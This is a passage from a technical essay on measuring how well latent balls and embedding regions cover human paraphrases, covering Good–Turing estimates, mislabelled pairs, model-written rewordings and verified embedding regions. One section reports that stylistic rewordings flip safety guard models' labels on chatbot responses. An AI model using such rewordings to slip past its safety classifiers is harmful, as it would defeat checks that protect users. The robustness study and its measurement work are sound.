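The share of people is the right figure for judging how a classifier will do in ordinary use. If an attacker can choose the wording, rare wordings matter as much as common ones, and the share of distinct wordings is closer to what we need. STAPLE's square-root weights fall between the two, so its weighted recall isn't the chance that a system has the next learner's answer. For "is my explanation clear?", the two most common Portuguese translations have weights of 0.267 and 0.162, a ratio of about 1.6. Squaring that ratio to undo the square root suggests that learners wrote the first about 2.7 times as often as the second.

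The twenty unique wordings also tell us how much the list is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the probability that the next person writes something not yet on the list:

probability of a new wording ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of rewordings collected, and N₁ is the number of wordings that occur exactly once. In the example, the estimate is 20/100, so about one person in five would add a new wording.

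If each person writes a given wording with probability p, that wording occurs exactly once among N people with probability N·p·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹. Adding this up over all wordings and dividing by N gives Σ p(1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the probability that one more person writes something new after N − 1 people have answered. The estimate is therefore correct on average for a sample with one person fewer. With 100 people, leaving one out changes this probability by less than one percentage point.

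A set containing only the 23 wordings would reproduce all 100 answers but only about 80% of future ones. The same warning applies to translation networks, lists of accepted answers, and a generator trained on the rewordings used to test it.

We don't need this correction to estimate the share of people whose answers a ball reproduces, as long as the ball was fixed before anyone collected the rewordings. Rare wordings turn up in the sample about as often as they will in future, so the share of sampled answers that the ball reproduces estimates the share for new people. If it reproduces all 100 answers, we can be 95% confident that it would reproduce at least 97% of new answers to the same sentence. The share of distinct wordings is harder to estimate, because N₁/N gives the total probability of the unseen wordings but not their number, and a total of 20% could be spread over thirty wordings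 or thirty million.

The estimate needs several independent rewordings of each sentence. Many paraphrase datasets have only one, so every wording occurs once and N₁/N is 100% no matter what people would have written. The estimate also can't be applied to Dreyer and Marcu's networks, which show the possible sentences but not how often people would choose them. The learner counts in STAPLE don't solve the problem either, because they include only translations on the accepted list and omit any correct answer missing from it.

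### Pairs that are not paraphrases

Some held-out pairs don't have the same meaning at all. If a share η of the pairs are false in this sense, the observed coverage c mixes two rates:

c = (1 − η)·t + η·f

Here t is the coverage of the true paraphrases, which we want to know, and f is the share of false pairs that the ball also reproduces. If η = 0.1 and c = 0.9, t can be anywhere from (0.9 − 0.1)/0.9, or 88.9%, when the ball reproduces every false pair, to 0.9/0.9, or 100%, when it reproduces none.

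Higher observed coverage isn't always better. If c is 95% and η is still 0.1, the ball must reproduce at least half of the false pairs, because true pairs make up only 90% of the total. A radius calibrated to cover 95% of such validation pairs will therefore let in many sentences with a different meaning.

An η of 0.1 is realistic for pairs that a language model has written and checked. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model, Qwen 1.5, to reword chatbot responses and then discard rewordings that changed the meaning. On a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, the model's precision as a judge was over 90% for highly similar pairs, so up to a tenth of the pairs it accepted there could have been wrong. Its error rate on its own rewordings may differ.

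Sentences written by people contain errors too. Dreyer and Marcu asked three English speakers to judge the network sentences closest to each human or machine translation. All three rated 10% of these sentences as less than fully grammatical, and all three rated 4% as worse than slightly odd. The judges checked only grammar, and a grammatical sentence can still have the wrong meaning.

Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, had people rate paraphrases for meaning on a scale from 0 to 100. Paraphrases written by people averaged 95.2. Those from a neural paraphraser averaged 91.7 when it returned its most probable sentences and 85.0 when it sampled words at random from the more likely options. These averages don't give η, because an average of 85 could come from a few completely wrong sentences or from many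 that are slightly off.

Checking a sample of the pairs by hand narrows the range. Suppose a ball reproduces 900 of 1,000 held-out rewordings:

1. People judge all 100 misses, without knowing that they are misses, and find that 60 aren't paraphrases. That leaves 40 true misses.
2. They also judge 100 of the 900 successes, chosen at random, and find 4 that aren't paraphrases. About 864 of the successes are then true.
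3. The true coverage is 864/904, or 95.6%.

The second step hardly affects the result. If 4 of 100 sampled successes are false pairs, the plausible rate among all successes runs from about 1% to 10%, but true coverage stays between 95.3% and 95.7% over that range. When coverage is high, most of the checking should focus on the misses. The sample of successes is still useful for finding f, which in this example is about 36 out of 96 false pairs, or 38%.

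### Rewordings written by models

Language models can write thousands of test rewordings cheaply. But if the model that writes them resembles the generator, the test will tend to contain wordings that the generator can easily produce, and coverage will look too high.

In the example with 100 people, the ball containing the three common wordings covers 80% of their answers. If a model writes one of those three wordings 98% of the time, the same ball covers 98% of the model's answers. A filter can also inflate coverage. Suppose the judge keeps all the common rewordings but mistakenly rejects three quarters of the unusual ones. Even if people wrote the rewordings, 80 common and 5 unusual ones would remain out of every 100, and coverage would rise to 94%.

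The experiments of Bawden and colleagues help to show how much the source matters. They wanted to know whether automatic paraphrases of one correct translation would match the phrases that translation systems use. They didn't test for exact recovery of held-out translations. Instead they measured the BLEU score of the systems' outputs against the enlarged set of references. On 500 sentences translated from German, they added three kinds of paraphrase to the original reference:

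| Added references | Lexical diversity | BLEU of the systems' outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five sampled from the paraphraser | 0.40 | 47.0 |
| Five written by people | 0.80 | 48.9 |
| Paraphrases forced to include phrases common in systems' outputs | 0.19 | 56.5 |

Lexical diversity is 0 when the paraphrases of a sentence all use the same words and 1 when they share none. The people were told to make their paraphrases as different as possible, so their score of 0.80 is probably higher than ordinary human variation. Their wording was far more varied than the paraphraser's, but it matched the systems' phrases only slightly better than the paraphraser's did.

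The forced paraphrases were the least varied of the three but matched best by a wide margin. Bawden and colleagues took the required phrases from half of the systems and evaluated on the other half, so the high score suggests that translation systems share phrases. A test set written by one model could favour another model in the same way. The shared phrases aren't always right. The forced paraphrases did no better than the human ones at making BLEU agree with people's judgements of the systems, and Bawden and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced paraphrases also matched more bad translations.

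These translation systems and paraphrasers date from 2019 and 2020, and current language models may write more varied sentences. However, Pinneri and Louizos show that the instruction given to a model can matter a great deal. They studied guard models, which classify a chatbot's responses as safe or unsafe, and counted how often at least one rewording of a response changed the label. Among responses that a guard had confidently rated safe, ordinary rewordings changed the label for less than 1%. Rewordings in the style of Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama or pirates changed it for 6.5% with LLaMA Guard and 18.9% with Granite Guardian. Some of these rewordings may have changed the meaning, so some of the label changes may not be mistakes.

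Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to give consistent scores on ordinary rewordings. They report that the improvement carried over to the new styles, and it did for responses the guards had confidently rated unsafe. But for responses confidently rated safe, which had the fewest label changes to begin with, label changes became more common in the new styles, at 10.0% and 26.9%. These figures describe classifiers, not coverage, but a latent ball tested only on ordinary rewordings could have the same weakness.

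The remedy is similar to leaving out one kind of corruption. We can collect rewordings from several sources, such as different groups of people, different instructions and models unrelated to the generator, and calibrate the radius on all but one source. Coverage on the remaining source then shows how well the radius works for rewordings from a source not used in calibration. As with the corruptions, we should report coverage separately for each source.

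### Weather and lighting are open-ended too

The twelve corruptions are a complete list only because the researchers chose them. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the fog program works from a flat photograph that doesn't record distance. The lighting dataset has 25 flash directions but no daylight through a window and no coloured lamps. A radius calibrated on these images applies to fog from that program or lighting from that flash, much as a radius calibrated on rewordings applies to rewordings by the people who wrote them.

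Image pairs have some advantages over sentence pairs here. Anyone can run the fog program again to get as many new examples as they need, with each corruption in a known proportion. The pairs are also more reliable, because the program starts from the original photograph and the lighting photographs all show the same scene. A severe corruption may make a frog unrecognisable, but nobody has to judge whether the foggy picture came from the clean one. For rewordings, researchers have to measure the share of false pairs.

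Lighting also varies continuously. Light from two sources adds up, so before the camera's own processing, a photograph with both flashes on is the sum of the photographs with each flash alone. We can therefore combine the 25 photographs of a room to make further test images under any mixture of those flashes. Two correct rewordings can't be added to make a third. Phrases can sometimes be swapped between them, as in the networks of Dreyer and Marcu, but people still have to check that the new sentence is grammatical and means the same thing.

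## Testing held-out sentences against regions of an embedding space

Recovering a rewording from a latent ball requires a decoder and a separate search for every pair of sentences. Researchers who verify language classifiers use a simpler test that replaces the ball with a region around the original sentence's embedding vector. They embed the held-out sentence with the same model and check whether its vector lies in that region.

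If E(x) is the vector for x, the simplest region is a cube with half-width ε. It contains x̃ when

|E(x̃)ⱼ − E(x)ⱼ| ≤ ε in every dimension j

Suppose E(x) is (0.10, −0.20, 0.05) and E(x̃) is (0.13, −0.24, 0.04). The coordinates differ by 0.03, 0.04 and 0.01, so the cube contains E(x̃) at ε = 0.05 but not at ε = 0.03.

This test is exact and needs no tolerance δ, whereas a search of a latent ball may miss a good code. The classifiers in this work take the embedding as their input, so if a verifier proves that every point in the region gets the same label, any x̃ inside it gets that label too. A proof about a generated image close to a foggy photograph doesn't guarantee the photograph's label.

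The disadvantage is that we cannot turn a point in the region back into a sentence. Most points in the region are not the embedding of any sentence, and a fully verified region may contain no sentence except x. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap, and also use the term when a sentence with a different meaning lands in the region. For example, the language model Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. We could look for such mistakes in an image generator's output by decoding points, but in an embedding region we can find only the mistakes we think to test for.

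### Cubes, boxes and the trade-off

Casadio and colleagues used two datasets. One has 6,800 questions put to a chatbot, and in half of them the user asks, or may be asking, whether it is a robot. The other has 2,917 queries, 1,417 of them medical. A classifier has to recognise the robot questions in the first dataset and the medical queries in the second. The researchers embedded the sentences with a small version of Sentence-BERT, reduced the vectors to 30 dimensions and drew regions around 3,400 robot questions and 989 medical queries.

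They then edited those same sentences automatically and measured what they call generalisability, the share of edited sentences whose vectors lie in at least one region. They also measured verifiability, the share of regions for which a verifier proves that the classifier always gives the right label. These are the results with a verifier called ERAN and a classifier that had no special training:

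| Regions | Robot edits inside | Robot regions proved | Medical edits inside | Medical regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, half-width 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cubes, half-width 0.05 | 38.47% | 0% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Boxes around word edits | 47.67% | 1.80% | – | – |
| Boxes around Polyjuice edits | – | – | 28.74% | 50.09% |
| One box for the whole class | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% | 0% |

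The small cubes are easy to verify, but only 10 of the 11,209 edited medical queries fell inside one. Making the cubes ten times as wide multiplies their volume by 10³⁰ and captures many more of the edited queries, but ERAN can verify almost none of these wider cubes.

The last row is for a single box around all the robot questions or all the medical queries. Casadio and colleagues shrank each box until it excluded every training sentence of the other class. The robot box still misses about half of the edited robot questions, although its volume is more than 10¹⁹ times that of a 0.05 cube.

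For the boxes in the middle rows, Casadio and colleagues edited each sentence, embedded the results and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The robot boxes come from six word edits per question, and the medical boxes from Polyjuice, a language model that writes altered versions of a sentence. They conclude that these boxes contain more sentences and are easier to verify because their shape is more precise.

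The robot data support the first half of that conclusion. The robot boxes have 1.28 times the volume of the 0.05 cubes but contain nine percentage points more of the edits. The medical boxes have about 200 times the volume of the cubes but contain only a quarter of a percentage point more. They do better in verification, where the share proved rises from 5% to 50%.

Part of the trade-off comes from ERAN, a verifier that uses approximations and so can fail to prove true properties. Marabou, which doesn't have this limitation, verified 1.79% of the 0.05 robot cubes and 37.96% of the medical ones. Adversarial training on the boxes helped further, with Marabou then verifying 45.12% of the robot boxes and 82.24% of the medical ones.

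A user benefits only when a question falls in a region with a proof, but the table's "inside" shares count all regions, with or without a proof. If edits are equally likely to fall in proved and unproved boxes, the trained classifiers have a proof for about 0.477 × 0.451 = 22% of the robot edits and 0.287 × 0.822 = 24% of the medical ones. Despite their many proofs, the small cubes give under 2% for the robot edits and under 0.1% for the medical ones.

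Generalisability also differs from coverage as we have defined it, because an edit of one question counts even if it lands in another question's region. This is reasonable for a filter, since a user's question has no known original, but it overstates how well the region around x covers variations of x. The difference probably matters most for the robot questions, which are often close to one another. Dropping a word from one can produce another that is already in the training data, which may be why even the smallest cubes contain 1.95% of the edits.

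### Edits from the same programs

The test sentences are new only in a narrow sense, because Casadio and colleagues made them from the same training sentences that define the regions. For the robot questions, they used five character edits, such as swapping two letters, and six word edits: deleting a word, repeating one, changing the word order, changing the tense, switching between singular and plural verbs, and adding or removing a negation. None of these is a full rewording like "Am I speaking with a person?" for "Are you a robot?" The medical test adds Polyjuice sentences, but most of its other edits are also character or word edits.

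Negating a question about whether the user is talking to a robot usually keeps its label, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about identity. Negation can matter more in a medical query, where "pain when straightening knee" would become "no pain when straightening knee". Casadio and colleagues say they left negation out of the medical test for this reason, yet their list of edits for that test includes it.

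The word boxes have a further advantage in this test because the program that supplied their corners also supplied test sentences. For example, a question with one verb has only one simple negation. If the program produces that negation once for the box and four times for the test, all four copies are inside the box by construction. The cubes don't have this advantage, so it could explain some of the nine-point difference.

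The 47.67% figure also doesn't show which edits the boxes contain. With four test edits of each type, a question has 24 word edits and 20 character edits. Boxes would score about 48% if they contained 80% of the word edits and 9% of the character edits, or if they contained 48% of each.

In a later experiment, Casadio and colleagues drew boxes around character edits, word edits and Vicuna rewordings together, and counted only the edits inside proved boxes. The test sentences appear to be the ones that defined the boxes. If so, each box contains all of its own edits, and the share of edits inside proved boxes should be close to the share of boxes proved. In one medical case, 70.61% of the boxes were proved and they contained 70.05% of the edits, so the second figure adds little to the verification result.

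A test on human rewordings would need to:

1. Fix the embedding model, the reduction to 30 dimensions and the regions before anyone looks at the test sentences.
2. Ask several people to reword each original, without showing them the edit programs' output.
3. Record whether each rewording falls in the region of its own original, in some other region, or in none, and whether that region has a proof.
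4. Check the pairs by hand, separate the results by source and compute intervals over original sentences, as for a latent ball.

An easier first step would be to embed the unmodified robot questions in the dataset's test split. Some of the dataset came from templates, so results for the questions that people wrote should be reported separately.

The same rewordings could set the size of the cubes. Casadio and colleagues chose 0.005 because it makes proofs easy. The largest difference in any dimension, max |E(x̃)ⱼ − E(x)ⱼ|, is the smallest half-width at which a cube around E(x) contains E(x̃). Using it as the conformal score gives a half-width with a chosen miss rate, and no search is needed because the score is exact. The half-width may well be far above 0.05, and the verifier would then probably prove nothing, but we would know how far the proofs are from covering what people write.

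### Sentences that don't belong in the region

Casadio and colleagues also measured embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence from the other class. They edited the other class's sentences in the same way, embedded them and checked whether any fell inside the boxes from the later experiment. In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 robot boxes (0.09%) contained such a sentence. None of the 989 medical boxes did. One of these sentences was "You a chump", an edit of "Are you a chump?"

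They conclude that the problem exists but doesn't seem severe. The figure understates it for three reasons.

The counts evidently include only boxes with a proof, because they change with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same. The percentages, however, use all boxes as the denominator. In the worst case, 21.89% of the boxes (about 744) had a proof, and 3 out of 744 is 0.4%.

Verification also removes most of the bad boxes before the count. If a box contains "Are you a chump?" and the classifier correctly labels it as something other than a robot question, the verifier can't prove that everything in the box gets the robot label, so the box is excluded. A box with a sentence that doesn't belong is counted only if the classifier mislabels that sentence too. We can therefore infer little about the other medical boxes from finding zero errors among the proved ones.

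Finally, the intruders all started as sentences of the other class. A rewording that started as a robot question and lost that meaning along the way doesn't count, even though the box was drawn to include it. Human ratings suggest that this happens often. Two annotators judged 290 pairs of original and edited sentences, including 50 Vicuna rewordings from each dataset. They rated similarity of meaning from 1 (completely different) to 4 (exactly the same), and said whether the label was still correct. Each cell gives the two annotators' figures:

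| Edits | Meaning rated 1 or 2 | Label no longer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, character and word edits | 14%, 16% | 1%, 5% |
| Robot, Vicuna rewordings | 26%, 24% | 20%, 24% |
| Medical, character and word edits | 4%, 20% | 0%, 0% |
| Medical, Vicuna rewordings | 26%, 30% | 4%, 0% |

About a quarter of Vicuna's rewordings had a clearly different meaning. For the robot questions, at least a fifth also no longer had the original label. If one rewording in five is bad and the failures are independent, a box drawn around four of them includes at least one bad sentence 59% of the time, far above 0.09%. This estimate is rough because failures probably cluster on difficult questions and the annotators often disagreed about which labels had changed (their agreement was 0.29, where 1 is perfect).

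Label and meaning need separate checks because a reworded sentence can keep its label while its meaning changes. Vicuna turned the medical query "How long will I be contagious?" into "How many years will I be contagious?", which is still a medical query but is a different question. Including it in the region is harmless if the classifier only has to recognise medical queries, but it is an error if the region is meant to contain rewordings of the original.

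Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad edits by keeping only those whose embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the original's. With Sentence-BERT, this kept 67% of Vicuna's rewordings of the robot questions and 99.2% of the word edits. If a sixth of the word edits were negations, at least 95% of the negated questions passed. A filter that uses an embedding can't catch bad edits that the embedding wrongly places close to the original.

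### The farthest rewording and the nearest change of meaning

A recent proposal measures both kinds of failure around a single sentence. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, scales every embedding to length 1 and compares two distances from the original x:

- R_inv is the distance to the farthest edit on a list of edits that keep the meaning.
- R_sig is the distance to the nearest edit on a list of edits that change it.

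A ball centred on x can contain every edit on the first list and none on the second only if R_inv is smaller than R_sig. Koomullil reports the gap R_sig² − R_inv², which is positive in that case.

Simple word counts are enough to show how the gap can be negative. Let x be "The committee rejected the plan". Each sentence becomes a vector with one entry per word, scaled to length 1:

| Sentence | Meaning | Distance from x |
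|---|---|---|
| The committee accepted the plan | changed | 0.53 |
| The committee turned down the plan | same | 0.63 |
| The committee did not reject the plan | changed | 0.70 |
| The plan did not get past the committee | same | 0.75 |

Here R_inv is 0.75 and R_sig is 0.53, so the gap is 0.29 − 0.57 = −0.28. No radius separates the rewordings from the sentences with the opposite meaning, because a ball large enough to contain both rewordings also contains both of those sentences. A ball of radius 0.6 contains "accepted" and neither rewording.

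A different shape might. The smallest box around x and its two rewordings has no width in the dimension for "accepted", because none of the three sentences uses that word, so it excludes the sentence. For the same reason, though, it excludes "The committee voted the plan down", since none of the three uses "voted". A box fitted tightly to a few known rewordings can keep out the wrong sentences and still miss most of the right ones. (The dimensions of a learned embedding don't correspond to single words, so the result is less clear-cut there.)

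Koomullil tested 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. For each question, GPT-5 wrote 25 edits that keep the meaning and 15 that change it, and a panel of three other language models checked them. A ball centred on the question could separate the two kinds of edit for 30% of the questions with an OpenAI embedding model and for 20% with an open one, all-mpnet-base-v2.

The result depended on the kinds of edit. When the first list contained only changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and the second only name swaps, the OpenAI model had a positive gap for 97% of the questions. When the first list contained full paraphrases and the second changed a single attribute, such as a date, the figure was 45%. Shorter lists make a positive gap easier to reach, because adding an edit can only raise R_inv or lower R_sig. A gap that is positive with 40 edits could become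 negative with 400, so the percentages are hard to interpret without the number of edits.

*Sentence Smith* (2025) uses a less strict measure, the share of triplets in which a paraphrase is closer to the original than a sentence with a changed meaning is. With Koomullil's lists, each question has 25 × 15 = 375 such comparisons, and a single wrong one makes the gap negative. An embedding model can therefore have high triplet accuracy but no safe radius for most sentences.

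Koomullil repeated the test on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens. The gap was positive for all 64 with the OpenAI model and for 63 with the open one. This is encouraging for longer texts, but the gap is surprisingly large. Its median was 0.39 with the OpenAI model, so for at least half of the paragraphs every edit on the second list had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or less with the original. That similarity is low if only one name or date changed. The meaning-changing edits may have rewritten more of the text than those for short questions did, so it would be worth counting the changed words before relying on the result.

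Word overlap matters in the short questions too. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, and reword it by replacing most of it. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measures overlap as the number of words two sentences share divided by the number of different words in both. This overlap averaged about 0.72 for minimal reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. When the overlap was the same for both, embeddings either stopped tending to place reversals closer or tended to place restatements closer instead. So a negative gap doesn't prove that an embedding model ignores negation, because the model may mostly be responding to shared words.

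*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested whether embedding models place a statement closer to one with the same opinion or one with the same vocabulary. GPT-4o rewrote statements by real participants in two ways, once with the same vocabulary and the opposite stance, and once with the same opinion in different words. The model all-mpnet-base placed the statement with the same opinion closer in only 8.2% of 875 cases, and the best of the four models did so in 48.3%. Statements with the same opinion are not strict paraphrases, but the result suggests that the open model in Koomullil's test depends heavily on vocabulary.

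For a coverage test, the cause of the negative gap matters less than whether the gap occurs on the sentences people write. If real rewordings share few words with the original and real reversals share many, the region will contain the reversals whatever the cause. Knowing the cause helps with fixing the gap. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) weights the dimensions of an embedding differently to make it more sensitive to negation. This modestly improved accuracy at choosing a paraphrase over a negated original, by an average of 4.51%.

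The second list should also contain only edits that should change the classifier's label, since only those need to stay outside the region. For the robot questions, "Are you not a robot?" needs the same answer as "Are you a robot?", so a region can contain both. GPT-5 wrote Koomullil's edits and other models judged them, so both distances are measured on model-written sentences. A few human rewordings that lie farther away could turn a positive gap negative.

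The comparison also works for a latent ball if we use the decoys as the second list and measure distance by the length of the code that the search finds for each sentence. These lengths are only upper bounds, so we can't be certain of the sign of the gap as we can with embeddings. If the radius that covers 95% of the rewordings also covers "The committee accepted the plan", a smaller radius will exclude that sentence only by also excluding some of the rewordings.
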